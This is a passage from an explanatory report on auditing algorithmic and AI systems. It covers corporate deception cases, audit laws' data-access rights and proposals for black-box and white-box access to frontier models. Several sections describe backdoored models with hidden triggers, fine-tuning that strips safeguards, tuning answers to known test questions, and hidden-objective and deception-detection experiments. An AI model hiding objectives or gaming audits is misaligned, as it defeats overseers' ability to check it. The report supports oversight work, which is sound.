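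California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it, too, had received an incomplete account. It said the video Cruise showed its officials ended when the taxi first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video in several meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had interfered and the employees had not mentioned the dragging. It severely criticised the company's leadership but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators.

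In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the charge under a three-year agreement, so the company avoided a conviction. They took into account its prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million in September for incomplete reports, as reported in *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

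An omission like this is easier to uncover than a missing set of log files, because a crash happens in public, with a victim, emergency crews and often bystanders. A regulator who knows that a video exists can also ask for the rest of it.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using it.

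Epic told its customers that the model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was proprietary, and customers had little independent evidence of how it would perform on their own patients.

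In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They worked at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which used Epic's software and so had both the model's scores and the patients' records. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

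| | Epic's figure | Michigan Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | – | 33% |
| Alerts that were for patients with sepsis | – | 12% |

The last two rows depend on the score at which the model raises an alert, and Wong and colleagues used a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 183 of the alerts, covering 7% of the sepsis cases, identified patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

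Much of the difference in AUC seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, because a warning is useful only in advance. When they added scores from the following three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. A model can do well on this looser measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. A hospital that took 0.80 as a measure of how well the model predicts sepsis would therefore be misled, which is a failure of construct validity.

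Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold could have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. It would be fairer to object that Michigan Medicine is a single health system and the model may have done better elsewhere.

In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Wong and colleagues did not accuse Epic of deceit, and nobody has shown any. A developer can report an honest figure from its own data and still mislead customers about what to expect.

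### What exposed the gaps

| Case | What exposed the gap | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Road tests by a university, then an employee's disclosure | Proved by guilty plea |
| Facebook's research data | Figures that Facebook had published separately | No evidence of any |
| Meta's Ad Library | Leaked internal documents | Alleged, and denied by Meta |
| Cruise | Information from another government agency | Admitted, without a conviction |
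| Epic's sepsis model | A hospital's own patient records | No evidence of any |

In most of these cases, someone had a second source of information about the same facts. It had to be one that the company had not prepared for the purpose, but it could be small or come from the company itself. Three cars were enough to expose Volkswagen, and Facebook's error emerged from two of its own releases. Auditors can also compare sources deliberately.

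Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a source of evidence works best when the company does not know about it. Suppose an auditor sends a lender some loan applications and checks that the answers treat two groups of applicants equally and are close to what the auditor would expect from a competent lender. If the lender can recognise these applications and knows what the auditor expects, it can send answers that pass both checks while treating its real customers differently. Such answers always exist unless the auditor's expectations rule out a fair lender. Volkswagen was in this position because the test sequence was public, and Meta reached it by working out the regulators' keywords. Neither could have done the same with an unannounced road test or with police reports from victims.

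The second source usually showed that something was wrong but not why. The road tests did not reveal Volkswagen's software, and the mismatch in Facebook's data did not show whether it was a mistake or a deception. Evidence of intent came from confessions, internal documents and criminal investigations. An auditor who finds a discrepancy can therefore reject a company's figures before anyone can prove that the company lied.

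These cases can't show how often selected evidence misleads people, because they are themselves a selected sample. They leave out the deceptions and mistakes that went undetected, and they probably come disproportionately from fields where outsiders can take their own measurements. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust, and a hospital knows which of its patients developed sepsis. But often only a chatbot's developer has records of what it told all of its users. If the developer left the worst conversations out of an auditor's file, there might be no independent evidence to contradict it. Second sources exposed most of the known cases, but that is no reason to think they expose most cases overall.

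## What data do audit laws entitle auditors to see?

Some laws that require audits also give the auditor a right to data. Others require only an audit, so the auditor has to get data from a company that may not want to share it.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers programs that score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a program only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rules for the audits.

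For a program that selects people, the auditor must calculate the *impact ratio*, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. This extends the disparate impact ratio to more than two groups. For a program that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

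Selection rates for combinations of race and sex can reveal a disparity that separate figures for race and sex understate. If a program recommends 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size, the rate for women is 0.83 times the rate for men, and the rate for Black applicants is 0.74 times the rate for white applicants. The rate for Black women, however, is only 0.60 times the rate for white men.

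Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the program, although doing so may breach other laws against discrimination.

Auditors must normally use *historical data*, which employers collected while using the program on real people. Several employers may pool their records in one audit, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the program. The rules set no minimum contribution, so a pool can hide one employer's results. Suppose one employer supplies 5% of the pooled records, and the program recommends 40% of men and 24% of women there, a ratio of 0.60. If the program recommends 40% of men and 38% of women at the other employers, the pooled ratio is 0.93, and every employer in the pool can post that figure.

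If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use *test data*. The rules define this as any data that is not historical, so synthetic records and constructed test cases both qualify. The summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was produced. The rules set no standard for the quality of test data and no threshold for how many historical records are too few.

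An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Readers can still work out the ratio, because the summary must give the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate.

Applicants whose sex or race is unknown leave a bigger gap, because the summary has to report only how many there are. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 say they are men, 3,000 say they are women and 4,000 do not answer. It recommends 50% of the known men and 45% of the known women, a ratio of 0.90. If the other 4,000 are half women and half men, and the program recommends 25% of those women and 50% of those men, the true ratio is 0.74, but the posted summary would still show 0.90. The department's guidance forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex. An employer that never asks for these details may therefore have no usable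 historical data and turn to test data instead.

The audit also leaves out age and disability, since the rules require figures only for sex, race and ethnicity.

The law does not entitle the auditor to see any data. The employer must obtain an audit, but neither the employer nor the vendor that built the program has to hand over complete records, and the auditor has nowhere to appeal if they refuse. The auditor can decline to sign, but the employer can then look for another auditor.

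### What the hiring law produced

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer uses a program.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a program meets this test. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such program, has decided that its program falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

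Posted audits are also a poor guide to hiring programs in general. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the program, or give its score slightly less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. Either way, the employer doesn't have to post the result, so posted audits are probably more favourable than unposted ones.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom carry out these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors faced practical and cultural obstacles in getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how often employers or vendors refuse requests, but one would expect auditors to have trouble getting data under a law that gives them no right to it.

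The city did little to make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain, since many will not know that a program scored them.

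### Audits and research under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer the auditor's questions. They must not hamper the audit or unduly influence it.

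The platform still chooses the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and in the previous year the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit.

A platform must show the auditor its records even when they are confidential. Auditors must keep what they learn secret, and the platform can remove confidential information from the published report, but regulators receive the full version. If an auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why, so refusals are recorded, which Local Law 144 doesn't ensure. The Act doesn't provide a tribunal where auditors can challenge a refusal, but the European Commission can treat obstruction as a breach and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

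Article 40 gives researchers a separate route to data. A *vetted researcher* must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that the project will help people understand risks to the EU as a whole, such as the spread of illegal content. The researcher applies to a national regulator. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data, and the platform must comply. The route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules (a delegated act) took effect. Examples in those rules of data that researchers might request include records of what a platform recommended to its users and the results of its experiments on new features.

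A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. It can do so only if it lacks access to the data or if disclosure would create significant risks to its security or to confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator has 15 days to decide.

Under this procedure, a platform may offer substitute data, such as totals in place of individual records, but the regulator must decide whether the substitute is good enough for the study. The regulator can also require researchers to work in a secure environment, which guards against leaks without changing what data they see.

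Article 40 limits what researchers can study, and they give no formal opinion on whether a platform has obeyed the law. But they choose their own questions, whereas the platform hires the auditor. The Act also entitles qualifying researchers to data already public on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing this access.

### Training data and models under the AI Act

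The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

For some high-risk systems, the developer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU rules. Under Annex VII of the Act, this body gets, where relevant to its task, full access to the data that the developer used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through a remote connection with security safeguards. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it.

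Access to the trained model and its parameters is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking the system, and must give reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. But the notified body has strong leverage in a dispute because it can refuse the certificate, though the developer can appeal that decision.

Few developers will face this kind of examination. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, developers check their own systems without a notified body. Outside examination applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. A European developer of a hiring program could therefore certify itself, though it would have to satisfy strict rules on data. A New York employer using the same program needs an outside audit,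 but the auditor has no right to data.

National authorities can examine any high-risk system later, with full access to its documentation and to the same training, validation and testing data. They can also demand the source code if tests and documents prove insufficient. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

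Even with full access under Annex VII, a notified body cannot test a population claim about real use, because it examines systems before they go on sale, when there are no records of their use on the public. It can still check the training data, for instance to see whether they underrepresent older women.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The developer can discuss the arrangements with the Commission's AI Office beforehand, but the Commission sets the deadline. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access.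 The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review it.

The Act does not require the Commission to use these investigative powers on every model or every year. Article 92 covers access to the model, not to users' conversations with it. Article 91 lets the Commission request further information about compliance, but the Act does not mention samples of user conversations.

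### American rules for the most advanced models

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026. The annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

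Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The wording is broad, but what is necessary depends on the claim under audit. The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, not whether a model is safe. The main requirement is to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

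The developer's plan therefore affects what the auditor can demand. If the plan commits the developer to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, the auditor has a good claim to the test records. If it commits the developer to search user conversations for signs of such misuse, the auditor can argue for access to a sample of those conversations. A developer with a vaguer plan could more easily refuse the same request. The Act limits what developers can leave out by listing ten subjects that every plan must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of models that the developer uses internally.

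A developer may restrict how the auditor handles the materials to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions don't entitle the developer to withhold files, but they could still weaken an audit. For example, an auditor who can't copy 50,000 test results may have to rely on the developer's software to analyse them.

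The Act has no procedure for deciding what is "reasonably necessary" when the two sides disagree. An auditor can't sue under it, because it creates no private right of action. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to failure to have an audit performed "as required", so the Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet this requirement.

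The Attorney General would have to learn of the refusal before making that argument. The auditor's report must describe the information that the auditor reviewed, and an honest auditor could record there what was missing, but the Act does not expressly require a list of refusals. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends that version to the state. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

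California and New York have no comparable duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Because neither state's law requires an audit, neither entitles an auditor to see any data. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The two laws require identical safety plans and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

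California's lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill included a third-party review of the safety plan and would have let the Attorney General see the plan without redactions. The final version follows California's approach.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works,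 and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The AI safety self-regulation accord between Trump and the technology industry gives the external auditor a task but does not state any right to data. *川普與科技業簽AI安全自律協議，稽核責任如何落實？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that the accord also doesn't specify who selects the auditor, how to handle conflicts of interest or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord has no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding.

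In December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor may start work before there are any standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

In its present form, the accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audits. Illinois will let developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

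| Rule | Who examines the system | What they may demand | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | Nothing specified | No procedure |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditor whom the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | Commission can fine the platform |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data named in the regulator's request | National regulator decides on any change |
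| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Development data; the model as a last resort | Notified body can refuse a certificate |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission or its experts | Access to the model, including source code | Commission can fine the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor whom the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" | No procedure, but the Attorney General can sue |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – |
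| White House accord | Auditor whom the company hires | Nothing specified | No procedure |

### What companies and critics want

AI companies backed the Illinois bill for compulsory audits, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. They may have supported it partly because the Act lets the developer choose the auditor, set the security conditions and make the redactions.

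Companies have resisted more when the demand was for users' data, as OpenAI did over its ChatGPT logs, or when outsiders could publish freely. The privacy argument against giving auditors access is strongest for users' conversations. It is much weaker for the results of a company's own safety tests, which need not contain anything about real users.

The Trump administration prefers to let companies oversee themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the accord's signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

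Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of AI systems, and so stands to gain from stricter requirements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified to make an assessment. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai argues that an evaluator needs enough evidence and the freedom to report bad findings, and warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.

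*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group the Transparency Coalition, argues for giving auditors access to developers' internal systems. The group compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved the energy company Enron's accounts as proof that a bad audit can destroy an auditor. The same example shows that access is not enough, because Arthur Andersen was Enron's auditor and could examine its books.

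*AI auditing* uses an imaginary insurer to show what access adds. An auditor sends the insurer invented applications and finds that its program charges people more in some districts. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor traces the difference to old data, collected when more young drivers lived in those districts, and can then propose a remedy. Farley and Lansang, who wrote the article, want governments to require audits by professionals who follow set standards and are subject to government oversight.

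Several states have started with oversight of auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that California passed two measures in 2026, one to create a registry that anyone offering AI audits must join, and another to have a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures. Virginia asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A licence would help a company's customers judge its auditor, but it would not give the auditor more of the company's data unless the new standards also covered access.

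## Which kinds of access have been proposed, and what does each add?

Illinois law entitles an auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Neither phrase makes clear whether an outsider may examine a model's internal activations, switch off its safety filters or only send it questions. Researchers have been proposing more specific definitions of access since 2022.

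### Using a model without holding a copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone examine it, but cannot take the weights back from people who misuse them. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders must rely on its claims about much of what the model can do. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed a compromise. Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets other people use it remotely. The developer limits what they can do with the model and stops them from evading those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it.

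Ordinary chatbots already work roughly this way, but Shevlane also had researchers in mind. A researcher who needs to look inside a model could write an analysis tool and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results.

The developer controls access in this scheme. Shevlane considered the objection that this concentrates power in the hands of AI developers, and replied that governments could set a minimum level of access. The objection is stronger for audits than for ordinary use, because the company being audited also decides what the auditor may do.

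Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what outside researchers would need from such an arrangement. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted access into five kinds:

- *Sampling* means sending prompts to a model automatically and recording its answers. It can include seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.
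- *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on new examples.
- *Inspecting* means reading the model's weights, activations and other internal values.
- *Modifying* means changing those values, for instance switching off part of the model to see how its behaviour changes.
- Background information covers the training data, the model's design, and related models for comparison, such as smaller versions.

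Limited access shaped what outsiders studied. Company researchers used only models they could access internally in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access helped determine which projects they pursued.

Evaluations of a model's abilities and safety needed the least access. The interviewees thought sampling was enough for many of them, though a university laboratory might not be able to afford enough queries for a statistically significant result. They expected deeper access to matter more as models became more capable.

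Missing background information caused a different problem for one researcher, who explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publication that this was wrong. Auditors face a similar risk if they do not know which version of a model answered their questions, because they cannot then say which version their findings describe.

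Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a *research API*, an interface for outside researchers with more functions than the commercial one. It would identify each model, keep old versions available so that others could repeat a study, show output probabilities and allow fine-tuning. Researchers would get only the access their project required, and the most sensitive kinds would go to the most trusted researchers.

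They also suggested taking some control over access away from the developer. A board independent of the company's own research could review each request, or a separate organisation could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. The board would be the weaker safeguard for an audit, since it could still be part of the company. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a national regulator decides on requests.

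### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, every known outside audit of a leading proprietary model had relied on black-box access, sometimes with a little documentation. Industry had argued that this was enough. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

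Much of their case is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a language model might receive, and has to guess which ones matter. A *backdoor*, for example, is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears. An auditor who never types the phrase won't see the misbehavior. The rule of three helps little here, because it puts an upper bound on how often a failure occurs in ordinary traffic, and an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

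White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate *gradients*, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output, and follow them towards an input that makes the model fail. Failures found this way can matter even for models the public can only query. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models and then also worked on the closed ones.

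An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safeguards. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may therefore still contain the relevant knowledge, and someone who stole the weights could recover it by fine-tuning the model.

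White-box methods can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which black-box tests do poorly. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to please liberal or conservative users. Even a thousand conversations without any sign of this would not rule it out in the next one. But if the auditor cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user has revealed liberal or conservative views, the model probably does not retain that information and so cannot use it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. An auditor may fail to find the information only because the tool was poor.

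Black-box auditors also cannot study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. An attacker who gets past the filter would have only the model to overcome. A developer that knows the test questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Outside-the-box access reveals problems that auditors could not find by examining the model. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse in them. A developer's own test results can show auditors which areas the developer has neglected.

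Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that audits that call for closer scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access. They reviewed a large body of research on particular techniques, but did not compare auditors with different access to the same system.

Later studies have made such comparisons, with mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the experiment does not show which it needed. Parrack and colleagues, also cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that tools for detecting deception from a model's internals did only slightly better than tools without access to them.

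### Three levels of access for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define "appropriate" access for tests of whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it, and combines the three into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3.

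| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning; probabilities of output words; the safety filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics in the training data; statements about internal test results; the safeguards' design and performance | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for tools and for generating text | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
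| Time | At least 20 working days | No change | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it includes much more than a customer gets, such as a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. When an ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is incapable of answering or has only been trained to refuse. If the version without that training also fails to answer, the evaluator can rule out trained refusal as the reason.

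The output probabilities in AL2 can save an evaluator many queries. Suppose a model answers a dangerous yes-or-no question with "yes" one time in a thousand. A black-box evaluator would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. An evaluator who can see the probabilities would see the 0.1% probability after asking once. Fine-tuning then shows whether a little extra training would make the answer common.

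AL3 allows the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues recommended. Charnock and colleagues think AL3 probably gives the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from models with public weights. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They also read the EU code of practice as requiring at least AL1, but a developer could dispute this because the code does not define "appropriate" access precisely.

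Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They argue that it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and that existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements, can probably handle those that remain. They also report that companies had already offered some of its elements on different occasions, including fine-tuning and output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American governments' testing institutes details of their safeguards and several versions of their safety filters. These precedents suggest that each of those elements is feasible, but they are weaker evidence that a company could provide all of AL2 at once for every major release. Time may be a greater obstacle than technology, since evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

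The names of the levels are not yet reliable shorthand. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted them four months later but changed what some levels include. They place the model's unedited reasoning and the developer's standing instructions in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place both in AL1. The meanings of "grey-box" and "white-box" vary too. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat it as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor could do, as well as the level's name.

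### What developers fear from deeper access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. They identified seven categories of security risk, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen login details.

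These risks differ by level of access. A dishonest evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses, and AL1 already includes such a version. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients might let an evaluator reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

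Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards including accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements, and rooms on the company's premises for reading sensitive documents. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that would let auditors run any white-box analysis but not copy the weights. They call this *de facto white-box access*. For auditors who need to work more freely, they recommend secure sites at the developer's offices, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

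Such an interface is hard to design because harmless-looking outputs can sometimes be combined to reconstruct weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers object to particular requests and get a ruling. They also argue that employees may threaten trade secrets more than auditors do, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

Another option is to keep the most sensitive work inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides the information auditors might need into structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (system documentation and internal reports), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results). A team of employees and outside specialists could reserve the most sensitive material for the employees and share the rest with the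 specialists. This protects secrets well, but the specialists would depend on the company's staff for evidence they could not examine themselves.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. They think backdoors are much easier to find with white-box access, and very hard to find by querying the model, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. But they accept that one kind of access can partly substitute for another. For example, an evaluator who sees output probabilities can manage with fewer queries.

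In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that measured such trades. They simulated auditors with different numbers of queries, amounts of computing power, and levels of access to the model's internals. Each simulated auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, and its number of adjustable values represented computing power.

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and the researchers varied how much of this process the probe could access. With the least access, the probe received only the model's final output. With more, it received the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and then the activations of the *hidden layers*, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times, on three tasks.

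### Estimating a fairness gap

In one task, the probe had to estimate a model's demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no decisions on artificial data with five columns. They rewarded some models for treating two groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. The probe saw 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the model's responses.

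They scored the probes by *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. If the true gap is 0.15 and two probes estimate 0.10 and 0.22, their errors are 0.05 and 0.07, so the mean absolute error is 0.06.

More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no decisions were nearly as informative as its internals.

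A parity gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs. An auditor who sees the model's activations learns more about how it decided each case, but still has the same number of cases to average.

### Spotting a falsified answer

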